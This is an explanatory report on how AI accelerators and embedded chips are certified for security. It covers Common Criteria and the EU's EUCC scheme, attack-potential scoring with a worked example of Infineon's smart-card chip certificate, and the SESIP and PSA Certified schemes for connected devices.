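# Certifying safe and secure AI in chips and embedded systems: national and international schemes

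## What it means to certify an AI chip

To certify an AI chip, an independent body examines it against written requirements and issues a document stating that it meets them. Certification is meant to provide hardware-level assurance, which is evidence that the physical chip and its firmware behave as specified, including under attack and after faults. AI accelerators are chips, or parts of chips, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Common types are graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones. Large models train and run on accelerators in data centres, while smaller models run on processors inside cars, cameras, factory machines and medical devices.

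No single scheme provides all of that evidence. Governments and industries set up the existing schemes separately, for products as different as passports, cars and cloud servers, and designed few of them for AI accelerators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the European Union's list of recommended security profiles for certified products. The revised list covered passports, payment terminals, secure chips and the tachographs that log lorry drivers' hours, but had no entry for AI accelerators. Guidance on AI hardware is only now starting to appear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 25 September 2026 on a first draft about the security of AI data centres. The law-firm summary in Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes the draft as voluntary for private companies.

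### The parts of an AI chip

A neural network's work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products, so an accelerator's compute cores contain many small circuits that multiply and add in parallel. A small, fast memory beside the cores holds some of the numbers, and separate memory chips hold most of them. Makers of data-centre accelerators stack these chips next to the processor in the same package, and this stacked memory is called high-bandwidth memory. The interconnect, which moves the data, includes wiring between the cores, a link to the host computer (usually PCI Express) and, in data centres, fast links between accelerators.

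Firmware is the low-level software that the manufacturer supplies with the chip. It runs on small control processors, starts the chip, sets its voltage and clock, and distributes work among the cores. Debug ports are connections that let engineers halt the chip and read or change its memory to find errors. A careful manufacturer locks these ports before sale, because anyone who can open one can bypass most other protections.

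The root of trust is the protected part that holds the chip's keys. At power-on it verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system and the application. ETN's *Tekoälyn tietoturva alkaa jo muistipiiristä*, a Finnish article that presents the view of the memory maker Winbond, describes this chain for AI devices outside the data centre. It also notes that a protected memory chip alone cannot secure an AI application, because security also depends on the software and the design of the whole system.

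### How a model reaches the chip

A model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model's output fits the training data. Developers usually keep the weights as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers during training. Chips work faster and use less power on shorter numbers, so engineers often compress the weights to 8 bits or fewer before deployment, a step called quantisation. In its simplest form, they choose a scale *s* for each layer and store every weight *w* as the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*); the chip then computes with *s* × *q*. If the weights in a layer lie between −1.27 and 1.27, a scale of 0.01 converts them to whole numbers from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.4213 becomes 42, and the chip uses 0.42. Rounding changes almost every weight, by at most half of *s*, so engineers have to measure afterwards whether the model still performs as well.

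A compiler then translates the network into instructions for one type of chip. It sets the order of the operations and where each block of weights is stored in memory, and it may merge steps to save time. The device receives the compressed weights and the compiled program together.

For certification, this means that tests passed by the developer's 32-bit version do not show that the version on the chip would pass them. The weights are also now stored in memory as ordinary bits, which someone can copy or change. For example, a weight of 0.42 may be stored as the integer 42, which is 00101010 in the usual signed format. Flipping the first bit changes the integer to −86 and the weight to −0.86.

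### Laws, standards, schemes and certificates

A standard states requirements, and following it is optional unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, shows how much depends on the choice of standard. A standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element is not enough for a buyer who wants an electrically safe pot. Similarly, a certificate for an accelerator's root of trust does not show a buyer whether the compute cores calculate correctly.

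A scheme is the set of rules that determine who may test a product, which requirements it is tested against, and who issues the certificate. Each scheme has an owner that maintains the rules. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the field, the owner can be a government authority, a trade association or the testing bodies.

A certificate is a statement that a product meets the requirements, issued by a third party independent of both the maker and the users. If the maker issues the statement, it is a self-declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with violations. A label, or mark, is the sign on the product or its packaging. According to IEC's (2021) summary of the standard on such marks, a third-party mark requires a scheme with surveillance,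 meaning repeated checks after the first approval.

A certificate by itself gives the buyer little legal protection. The ISO/IEC vocabulary, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, notes that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or other legal guarantee. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), defines an assurance level as a basis for confidence which "as such does not measure the security" of the product. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly.

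Certification under that Act is voluntary, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in *EU Certification Cornerstone* that certificates commonly serve as requirements. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed repealing and replacing the Act (*The Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026).

Conformity assessors use "attestation" for any formal statement that a product meets its requirements. Chip engineers use it for a chip's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it runs, which a remote party can check. From here on, this report uses the word only in the engineers' sense.

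### One chip's path to a certificate

A company that wants a European security certificate for its accelerator can apply under the EUCC, a scheme set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The scheme builds on Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The regulation does not allow self-assessment, so the company cannot declare its own compliance.

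The company first decides what to submit. The target of evaluation is the exact part and version of a product that the laboratory examines, and the regulation allows it to be a product "or part thereof". The company could submit the whole accelerator or only the root of trust, but a certificate for one part is not evidence about the rest. It then states its security claims for that target in a document called the security target.

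Next the company applies to a certification body and an evaluation laboratory. It gives both the design evidence, with source code where necessary, and explains how it handles vulnerability reports. It also signs a list of commitments, including that every unit it sells under the certificate will be strictly identical to the one examined. The laboratory tests the security functions, searches for weaknesses and records its verdicts in a technical report. The certification body checks that report against the evidence and confirms that the laboratory applied the prescribed methods correctly before it issues the certificate. It must make clear in the certificate or the published report whether the whole product passed or only parts of it. The company may then put a mark on the chip, with a QR code that links to the documents.

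The laboratory and the certification body must also be accredited, which means that a national accreditation body formally confirms that each is competent for its tasks. ENISA (2025) published the requirements for accrediting laboratories. European Accreditation reports that several national bodies already accredit organisations for the EUCC and that an EU database lists those approved. For the higher of the scheme's two assurance levels, a national cybersecurity authority must also authorise the laboratories and certification bodies, after interviews and at least one pilot case. Internationally, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the roles of two earlier accreditation organisations on 1 January 2026, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

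An assessment without official standing may be thorough and still produce no legal certificate. The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced an assessment of high-risk biometric AI in October 2026, but it was still working towards designation under the EU's AI Act. Until BSI is designated, the service only helps companies prepare, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

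A NIST presentation describes the purpose of surveillance with the question "What about assurances next week?" An EUCC certificate normally runs for five years at most. During that time the company must watch for new vulnerabilities, the certification body follows up complaints, and the national authority checks a sample of at least 4% of certificates every year. If the authority checked only that minimum and chose at random, it would check fewer than one certificate in five over five years. In practice it selects by risk, so some products are much more likely to be checked than others. If a chip no longer conforms, the company has up to 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate, normally for no more than 42 days, and the company must then inform its purchasers and stop promoting the chip as certified. If the company doesn't propose an acceptable remedy,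 the certificate is suspended or withdrawn.

Updates are hard to reconcile with certification. Under the European Commission's December 2025 amendment, minor changes require only maintenance of the certificate, but major changes, which may weaken the assurance, require a new evaluation. The amendment lists a repair that closes an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. A manufacturer that fixes such a vulnerability in certified firmware must therefore send the new version back to the laboratory, and customers who install it before the evaluation is finished are running a version the certificate does not cover.

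### Safety and security

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctioning electronics. Security is protection against deliberate attacks, and a chip can have either without the other.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes Attack, in which an adversary with physical access to a GPU can read the unencrypted traffic on its PCI Express link and extract an entire neural network. This is a failure of security, because the attacker exploits hardware that is not malfunctioning. Hardware can also fail without an attacker. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta encountered new kinds of failure, including memory-access faults and wrong results that raised no error, when it added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had held only Nvidia's. The rate of failed training runs more than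 halved from its peak as engineers resolved these problems. In a data centre such a fault wastes time and money, but in the processor behind a car's camera it could keep the brakes from reacting to a pedestrian, which would be a failure of functional safety.

Random faults and deliberate attacks call for different tests. Random faults have rates, so a safety engineer can calculate whether a check that catches 99 in 100 is good enough. An attacker will look for the one fault the check misses and repeat it at will. Common Criteria therefore has a scale, AVA_VAN, for the strength of attacker the product faced in testing (and another, EAL, for the overall depth of the evaluation), while the car industry grades the safety integrity a function needs on the ASIL scale, from A to D.

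### Threats and faults

Several attacks require physical access to the chip. In a side-channel attack, the attacker recovers secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. The traditional target is a cryptographic key, but an AI chip can reveal its model too. The survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) cites researchers who reverse-engineered neural network architectures from electromagnetic emissions. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or temperature so that it skips a check or computes wrongly. For instance, a well-timed dip in voltage can make a chip skip the check that would have rejected forged firmware. In microprobing, which is cruder and more expensive, the attacker opens the package and places needles on the wiring inside.

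Firmware tampering means altering or replacing the chip's low-level software, which controls much of what runs above it. It can also undo defences against other kinds of attack. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes using an AI chip's built-in performance monitors to defend against attacks that flip bits in the model's weights, but concedes that the protection drops to that of the underlying platform once someone has compromised the trusted firmware.

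Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, by copying them from memory, from storage, or from a link, as in the Hermes case. The copy works as well as the original, and the thief avoids the cost of training. One defence is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that has produced a valid attestation. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a scheme of this type from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

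A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to the circuit itself. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which designs an attack split between a model's weights and the circuit, assumes an adversary who controls either the foundry or the design and verification stages before manufacture. It acknowledges that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep-learning accelerators. The evidence for the threat is therefore mostly academic, but the threat is hard to dismiss because a trojan could bypass any monitor on the same chip, as *BARE-AI* admits about its own monitor.

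Hardware can fail at random, without an attacker, when a stray particle flips a memory cell or a transistor wears out. Many such faults stop the machine, so operators notice them. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports second-hand that Meta's training of the Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, is harder to deal with. The same work reports, also second-hand, that it affects roughly one machine in 1,000 in Meta's fleet. Memory in data-centre chips usually carries error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal and repair flips, but silent corruption gets past them, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains. For example, if a faulty arithmetic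 circuit produces a wrong number, the memory stores that number without error. In simulated faults on a production-class GPU, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that only a minority of the errors were single-bit flips.

### Three questions for every scheme

Even certificates that their holders advertise for AI can differ widely in what the laboratory examined, which attacker or fault it tested against, and whether any of the testing was specific to AI.

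In October 2026 PUFsecurity (2026) announced that its root of trust had passed a review under OCP S.A.F.E., a programme of the Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. The reviewers examined one block, which chip designers build into their own products, for resistance to fault injection and side-channel attacks. The press release presents the block as a foundation for AI data centres, but the tests it describes would be the same for a chip that never ran a neural network. By contrast, one of the British Standards Institution's new assessments, as Biometric Update describes it, tests finished applications of large language models for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. That assessment is entirely specific to AI but does not cover the chip underneath.

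## Common Criteria and the EU's EUCC scheme: certificates for secure chips

The EUCC is based on two international standards. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the Common Criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 sets out how laboratories carry out the evaluation. Chip makers have long used Common Criteria for secure microcontrollers, the small tamper-resistant processors that hold the keys in bank cards, passports and phones. These processors do much the same job as the root of trust in an AI accelerator, though they do not run neural networks. Their certificates are therefore a good guide to what Common Criteria could establish about that part of an AI chip.

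### Protection profiles and security targets

Common Criteria uses protection profiles to give chip makers a shared way to describe security, so that buyers can compare their products. A protection profile is a set of security requirements for a whole category of product, independent of any one design. A company's security target can claim conformity with a profile and add other requirements. Some requirements concern what the chip does, such as encrypting its memory or shutting down when someone tampers with it. Others concern the evidence, including which design documents the company must hand over, how it must control its development sites, and how hard the laboratory must try to break the chip.

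The laboratory checks the design evidence and the security of the sites that develop and handle the chip, and it attacks the chip. For the strongest grade of attack testing, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) suggests about three person-months on a new chip. A laboratory may spend more or less if it explains why to the certification body.

### What EAL and AVA_VAN measure

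The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7. At higher levels, the company supplies more design evidence and describes the design more rigorously. EAL 6, for example, requires a formal model of the chip's security policy, meaning a mathematical description of the rules the chip enforces. "Augmented", or a plus sign after the number, means that the evaluation included requirements beyond the standard set for that level.

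The AVA_VAN scale for vulnerability analysis runs from 1 to 5. CENELEC's draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) matches AVA_VAN.4 to an attacker of moderate potential and AVA_VAN.5 to one of high potential.

A product can have a high AVA_VAN level without a high EAL. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025), the list kept by a Dutch certification body, includes NXP smart-card software certified at EAL 4 with AVA_VAN.5. A chip with EAL 6 and AVA_VAN.5 withstood attackers of the same strength, but the laboratory saw more evidence about how the company designed it. For a buyer mainly worried about someone extracting keys from the chip, AVA_VAN is more informative.

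A product's AVA_VAN level determines its EUCC level. Under the EUCC regulation, "substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5. TrustCB's two certificates at "substantial" went to a Cisco server-management product and a family of Huawei routers, both at EAL 2. Because "high" covers three AVA_VAN levels, buyers also need to check the AVA_VAN number.

In Germany, a government body, the Federal Office for Information Security, issues the certificates at level "high". Private bodies can also obtain authorisation. TrustCB has issued certificates at AVA_VAN.5, and the testing company atsec reports in *One Year of EUCC* that its own certification body may certify up to AVA_VAN.4.

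Until early 2026, companies could choose a national Common Criteria scheme in several EU countries. According to atsec, those schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, which leaves the EUCC as the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition in the EU. Under the Cybersecurity Act, certificates already issued by the national schemes stay valid until they expire, so buyers will see both kinds for some years.

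### A real certificate: Infineon's smart-card chip

On 17 February 2026 the German security office issued certificate EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001 to Infineon for a secure microcontroller with a 32-bit Arm processor, meant for smart cards. The laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik in Essen completed the evaluation on 18 December 2025 (German security office, 2026). The certificate is valid until 16 February 2031. Its assurance level is "high" with AVA_VAN.5, and its assurance package is EAL 6 augmented by two components. Countries outside the EU that take part in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement accept the certificate only up to EAL 2, plus the component on fixing flaws.

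That component, ALC_FLR.1, requires Infineon to have a basic process for correcting security flaws. The other, ATE_SDP.1, is a test that Infineon defined itself. The chip has sensors that react to abnormal light, voltage, temperature or clock frequency. It also detects digital errors by running the same instructions in step on two copies of the processor and by storing extra bits in memory that reveal altered data. Infineon's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11/R11/M11 with optional Crypto Suite Security Target Lite* (2025), the public version of the security target, explains why ordinary attack testing reveals little about the error detection. In most physical attacks the sensors react first, so the error detection is never triggered. Yet sensors may become less effective as attackers' equipment improves. For example, a future laser with a smaller spot might pass between the light sensors. Infineon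 therefore added an exhaustive test of the error detection.

Common Criteria lets a company define a new test where the standard ones leave a gap. The maker of an AI accelerator could in principle do this for its compute cores, but it would have to persuade the certification body to accept the method.

TÜV tested all of the chip's security functions against attack. The evaluators tried attacks that physically alter the chip and attacks that leave it intact, and concluded that the chip resists attackers with high attack potential in its intended environment. The public report gives this conclusion but does not describe the individual attacks, because the laboratory's technical report is confidential. Buyers therefore have to rely on the laboratory and the office that supervised it.

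### Inside and outside the target of evaluation

The target of evaluation consists of the chip, its firmware, three software libraries (one of them an optional cryptographic library) and seven manuals. The manuals are included because the chip is secure only if customers follow them. The hardware includes the processor, encrypted memory, random-number generators, cryptographic coprocessors, sensors and an alarm system that puts the chip into a secure state when it detects tampering.

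Infineon lists no neural-network unit among the hardware blocks. The "ML" in the cryptographic functions stands for "module lattice", a type of mathematics used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The evaluation did not cover the operating system and applications that customers load onto the chip, or delivery from Infineon to the card manufacturer. The German security office also did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, though it marked those that fall below 120 bits of security, including Triple-DES and RSA with keys shorter than 2,800 bits. TÜV checked that the chip implements such algorithms without weaknesses, but this does not rule out weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

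Some parts of the target of evaluation provide no protection unless the customer acts. The coprocessor that speeds up the long calculations in RSA has no security countermeasures, so the software that uses it must supply them, as Infineon's optional library does. If a customer writes its own RSA code instead, the chip is still certified, but the certificate is not evidence that the customer's RSA keys are safe from side-channel attacks.

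TÜV tested one chip type, made at a TSMC plant in Taiwan, with every feature switched on. The certificate extends to the other variants because they differ only in which features Infineon has blocked. The one-page certificate, the German security office's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11, R11, M11 with optional Crypto Suite* (2026), covers only the specified version in its evaluated configuration and disclaims any endorsement or warranty. In a webinar on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2025) warned that an EUCC certificate used to meet the act may cover less of a product than the act does.

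### How laboratories score an attack

AVA_VAN.5 means, roughly, that the laboratory found no workable attack on the chip that scores below 31 points, where points measure the effort an attacker would need. For smart cards and similar devices, the points come from ENISA's document on attack potential. The tables used here are from the February 2025 draft of its second version. The document's web page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), gives 16 December 2025 as the date of the final, applicable text. Slides published in May 2026 by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, give the same score bands as the draft.

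The evaluator scores six factors: the time the attack takes, the attacker's expertise, the inside knowledge required, the number of chips used up, the equipment, and any special test samples. Most are scored twice, once for the effort of identification (developing the attack and demonstrating that it works) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another chip, assuming a different person follows written instructions). The general Common Criteria method, which is meant for all IT products, combines the two phases. Smart-card specialists separate them because an attack that took a lot of effort to develop can become easy for everyone else once someone publishes the instructions.

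The following example is invented, but the points are ENISA's. An attacker wants to extract a key from a secure microcontroller.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month | 5 | Less than one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Access to chips | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
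| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | Not required | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| Total | | 15 | | 10 |

An expert can devise or adapt attacks, while a proficient attacker can only follow an existing procedure. Restricted knowledge is information that the maker shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Specialised equipment costs between €10,000 and €200,000.

The attack's total score is 25. A score of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. Below 16, the chip earns no rating. If this is the easiest attack the laboratory can find, the chip meets AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5.

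If the maker adds a countermeasure, and repeating the attack then takes more than a month instead of less than a week, exploitation time rises from 4 points to 8 and the total to 29, which is still moderate. If the attacker also needs design details that the maker shares only within a few internal teams, that knowledge is rated "sensitive" and earns 4 points in identification instead of 2, which brings the total to 31. The chip now meets AVA_VAN.5, but two of its points come from keeping the design secret. The maker of an open-source chip would have to earn those points in some other way, because ENISA treats a published design as public or at most restricted knowledge.

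Some attacks count as "not practical", and that alone gives the chip a high rating. This can happen when an attack uses up too many chips. The limit for developing an attack is *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) or 2,000 chips, whichever is lower, where *n* is the number of chips the maker expects to produce. For a production run of 20,000, the limit is 1,025 chips.

The scores depend on judgement. ENISA notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip, so evaluators have to estimate how long a longer attack would take. They also often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out. A difference of one or two points around the threshold could therefore reflect the evaluators' estimates as much as the chip's resistance to attack. The company can challenge the score, and if it cannot agree with the laboratory, the certification body decides.

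### Machine learning as the evaluator's tool

Laboratories also use machine learning to attack chips, including ones that run no AI, such as those in ordinary bank cards. Side-channel measurements are noisy, so the evaluator needs a statistical model linking them to the secret inside the chip. A machine-learning system can learn such a model from measurements of a copy of the chip whose secrets the evaluator already knows. ENISA groups this method with older "profiled" attacks, which also use such a copy.

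These attacks are awkward to score because often only a laboratory can get the copy. The maker may supply an "open sample", on which the evaluator can run test software or switch off protections, or a sample with known secrets. ENISA's table adds points for such samples, from 0 if anyone can get them to 9 if they never leave the maker's premises. The evaluator scores the attack with and without the sample, and normally the lower figure counts.

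For example, an attack might score 31 without an open sample and take more than a month to develop. With one, development might take less than a week, which lowers the points for time from 5 to 2. If the maker hands out open samples under a non-disclosure agreement, using one adds 2 points, so the score is 30 and the chip fails AVA_VAN.5 by one point. If the maker shares them only under strict contracts, using one adds 5 points, so the score is 33. The lower score of 31 then counts, and the chip passes.

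Supervised machine learning, which learns from examples with known answers, poses a harder problem because the attack cannot work without a suitable copy of the chip to train on. If no such copy is publicly available, and the maker formally declares that chips in the field do not offer the function the laboratory used, the attack counts as "not practical" and does not affect the rating, even if it succeeded in the laboratory. This is defensible if real attackers cannot train their model, but they might train it on a "sibling product", a similar chip on sale with fewer protections or more functions. The maker has to analyse that possibility, and the laboratory adjusts the points if such a product exists. The analysis depends heavily on how well the maker knows its own product range. If the maker later changes its declaration, the chip is reassessed.

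The computing power needed for machine learning adds little to an attack's score. ENISA classes a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, like a voltage supply, so using one adds 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation. As these cards get faster, attackers can do more for the same number of points.

The certification report on the Infineon chip lists the guidance that applied to the evaluation, including the German security office's notes on random-number generators, formal methods and reuse of results. None of the titles mentions machine learning. One item is a confidential 2022 catalogue of attack methods, so the public documents do not show whether TÜV used machine learning on this chip.

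### What happens after the certificate

A certificate confirms the chip's resistance on the day of issue, but attackers keep improving, and the scoring rules allow for this. The time and expertise spent developing a new type of attack count towards its score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that date, the same type of attack scores lower, so a chip that reached exactly 31 points could fall below the threshold without having changed.

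Infineon must report vulnerabilities it discovers to the certification body and maintain a procedure for disclosing them. It must also state on its website how long it will provide security updates, how users and researchers can report problems, and where it lists known vulnerabilities. The German security office recommends a regular reassessment, for example every year, when another product or a user's risk management relies on the result. It expects users to plan their own measures against new attacks until a reassessment takes place.

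### The 2026 protection profiles

The Infineon certificate uses a protection profile from 2014, BSI-CC-PP-0084-2014. Because Infineon applied the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, it had to explain in its security target why changes in the standard did not affect its claim to meet the older profile. A new version, BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026, follows the 2022 edition. Eurosmart, the trade association for the digital security industry, issued the new version and a companion document, and the German security office certified both. *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (Eurosmart, 2026) announced them in March.

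The new profile describes a tamper-resistant chip with a processor, security hardware, memory, input and output interfaces and, optionally, software from the chip's maker. Five optional packages cover the chip's ability to prove its identity, the secure loading of data in controlled or uncontrolled environments, cryptographic services, and control over which parts of memory a program may use. Under the companion document, PP-0125, a maker can have some of these functions evaluated more rigorously than the rest of the chip, with a formal security model. PP-0125 also covers limits on the chip's test features.

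Eurosmart's summary of the two documents does not mention AI, neural-network units or model weights. The full texts may mention them in passing, but the summary shows that AI was not a main subject of the revision. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales sell secure chips and also paid for the requirements that laboratories test those chips against, though the German security office's certification provides an outside check. Eurosmart is preparing a third version meant to incorporate the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

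### Reusing a certified chip in a larger product

Most buyers get a secure microcontroller inside a card or phone, where it runs an operating system and applications. Composite evaluation allows a laboratory to assess the chip and software together without testing the chip again. The laboratory treats the certified chip as the platform and the added software as the application, and concentrates on the application and how it uses the chip.

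A second laboratory, which evaluates the software on the chip, needs more detail than the chip's public report contains. The laboratory that tested the chip therefore writes a separate confidential report with the results that later evaluators must take into account. The second laboratory checks whether the software follows the chip's security manuals. If a manual tells programmers to add a countermeasure to a calculation, the laboratory must confirm that they did so and that the countermeasure works. ENISA estimates that this stage takes one to three person-months of attack testing at AVA_VAN.5.

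Evaluation results can be reused in several layers. An operating system evaluated on a certified chip can itself become the platform for a payment application. The NXP certificates on TrustCB's list are of this layered type, covering NXP's card software running on its own secure chips. A new attack that weakens the chip may also weaken the products built on it, so the German security office tells later evaluators to check its list for updates before they reuse a result.

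A company that makes AI processors could use the same approach and have only the processor's secure subsystem certified. The guidance for the Infineon evaluation includes an ENISA document that extends the security-architecture rules for smart cards to secure subsystems inside larger chips. A later evaluation of the whole processor could build on the subsystem's certification, but it would still need requirements and tests for the compute cores, the high-bandwidth memory and the links between chips.

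### AI accelerators on the certificate lists

TrustCB lists six EUCC certificates, the newest dated 16 January 2026, and none mentions an AI accelerator. Four cover NXP's card software, one covers the Cisco product and one covers the Huawei routers. The titles do not describe every circuit in these products, and the sample is small because it comes from one body, while ENISA and other certification bodies also publish certificates.

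The scheme's supporting documents suggest why such a certificate would be difficult to obtain at the highest levels. ENISA's overview page, *EUCC Certification Scheme*, lists detailed technical guidance for two groups of hardware: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes, meaning equipment in a protective enclosure. A root of trust could plausibly fit the first group. A laboratory evaluating the compute cores of a data-centre accelerator would have to start from the general Common Criteria method, with no points table for that kind of hardware and no agreed list of attacks to try.

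## SESIP, PSA Certified and device labels: certificates for connected chips

Common Criteria suits a chip whose main purpose is to protect cryptographic keys. Most chips in connected devices have another main purpose, such as running a thermostat, a door lock or a camera, and security is only one of their features. A chipmaker may sell the same chip to hundreds of device companies, each of which adds its own software and perhaps a radio or a secure chip from another supplier.

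Atallah (2022), writing from the chip maker NXP in *What is SESIP*, explained that if a laboratory tests every finished product from scratch, it examines the same chip and start-up code repeatedly, which costs time and money. The company that sells the device also needs help from the developers of its components to show that it complies. In a statement carried by the trade magazine Security Buyer, Atallah added that national and regional rules on connected devices had multiplied, and that companies without security expertise must choose the right requirements, implement them and show that they have done so.

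### SESIP: one evaluation, many products

The industry responded with the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP). The internet of things (IoT) means everyday devices with a network connection. A platform is what the device maker builds on, which can be a chip, its firmware, an operating system or a part of one of these. GlobalPlatform owns the methodology and adapted its requirements from Common Criteria for such platforms.

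The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC based the standard EN 17927 on SESIP. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP)* (EVS, 2023), says the standard aims to make independent evaluations comparable and reusable. EN 17927 describes an evaluation method and is not itself a certification scheme.

SESIP has five assurance levels. At level 1 the laboratory mostly checks the maker's own assessment. At level 2 it attacks the product without seeing the source code, and at level 3 it has the source code. Levels 4 and 5 assume the same strength of attacker as AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

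Nearly all makers choose the lower levels. Of roughly a hundred entries on TrustCB's SESIP list, one is at level 4 (a secure chip from NXP) and one is at level 5 (Google's pKVM, software that isolates programs on the same device from each other). The pKVM certificate is the only one that cites EN 17927, and the others cite GlobalPlatform's own document. Besides whole microcontrollers, the list includes memory chips, operating systems and design blocks that chip companies license. Nine entries withhold the names of the product and its maker, so buyers cannot use them to check a maker's claim.

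### PSA Certified and its new owner

PSA Certified is narrower, certifying the root of trust in a connected chip. It is named after the Platform Security Architecture, a specification by Arm, which designs the processor cores in many of these chips. Arm and six partners from security evaluation laboratories launched the scheme in 2019, according to its co-founder Coombs.

Arm donated PSA Certified to GlobalPlatform in September 2025, so GlobalPlatform now controls both SESIP and PSA Certified. In 2026 GlobalPlatform also took over the PSA Certified APIs, the software interfaces through which programs use a chip's security functions. Arm's Paul Williamson gave independent governance as one reason for the transfer in GlobalPlatform's announcement. It was a reasonable concern, since Arm sells designs to the companies whose chips are evaluated under the scheme. The laboratories also have a stake,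 because several of them and TrustCB wrote the 2022 requirements with Arm, and they test and certify against those requirements.

PSA Certified has three main levels:

- At Level 1 the chip maker fills in a questionnaire and a laboratory reviews the answers.
- At Level 2 a laboratory spends a fixed time attacking the root of trust. The PSA Certified (2025) profile for this level is meant for devices that need protection against basic software attacks.
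- Level 3 is also a fixed-time evaluation, but it adds physical attacks. The 2025 profile from PSA Certified (2025) sets the attacker's strength at "enhanced-basic", which on the Common Criteria scale is two steps below the "high" that Infineon's smart-card chip had to withstand.

The fixed evaluation time makes the cost affordable and predictable. It also limits the assurance a pass provides, because the laboratory may miss attacks that take longer than the allotted time to develop.

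A Level 2 chip can gain physical protection by working with a separate secure chip that has passed at Level 3, and the pair then qualifies as "Level 2+SE", for "secure element". Another PSA certification covers only the software interfaces, and GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Trademark License Agreement and Guidelines* (2025) defines it as passing a test suite. Passing shows that the interfaces work as specified, which is useful to programmers but is not evidence that the chip resists attack.

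The working group that maintains PSA Certified aims to follow the SESIP method "wherever feasible" while keeping PSA's own requirements, according to GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Working Group*. One evaluation can support both a SESIP and a PSA certificate. PSA Certified publishes its Level 2 and Level 3 requirements as SESIP profiles, which play the same role as protection profiles in Common Criteria. The HX6538 microcontroller from the Taiwanese company Himax, for example, received SESIP level 2 and PSA Certified Level 2 on the same day in November 2024, after testing by the same laboratory.

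### The functions a chip may claim

SESIP gives chip makers a menu of security functions, and each profile makes some of them compulsory. The fullest public example is a 2022 profile from PSA Certified (2022) for components of a root of trust at Level 3. The menu covers these functions:

- proving which product and which individual chip this is
- starting only genuine firmware and updating it securely
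- signing an attestation of the chip's identity and state
- encrypting data, generating random numbers, and creating and storing keys
- keeping the root of trust separate from other software
- resisting physical attack
- protecting communication, stored data and debug ports, and keeping a log of security events.

None of these functions concerns whether the chip calculates correctly. The function most relevant to AI is secure storage, which is optional in the profile. A maker could use it to protect model weights, including weights stored outside the chip.

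A component is one part of a root of trust, such as a cryptographic engine or an external secure chip, and the rest of the system must supply the missing functions. The component profile therefore makes almost everything optional. The maker need only claim that the product can prove its identity, and either support secure updates or explain why they do not apply. Because components vary so much, the profile also omits the full Level 3 profile's guideline on how much effort the laboratory should put into attacks.

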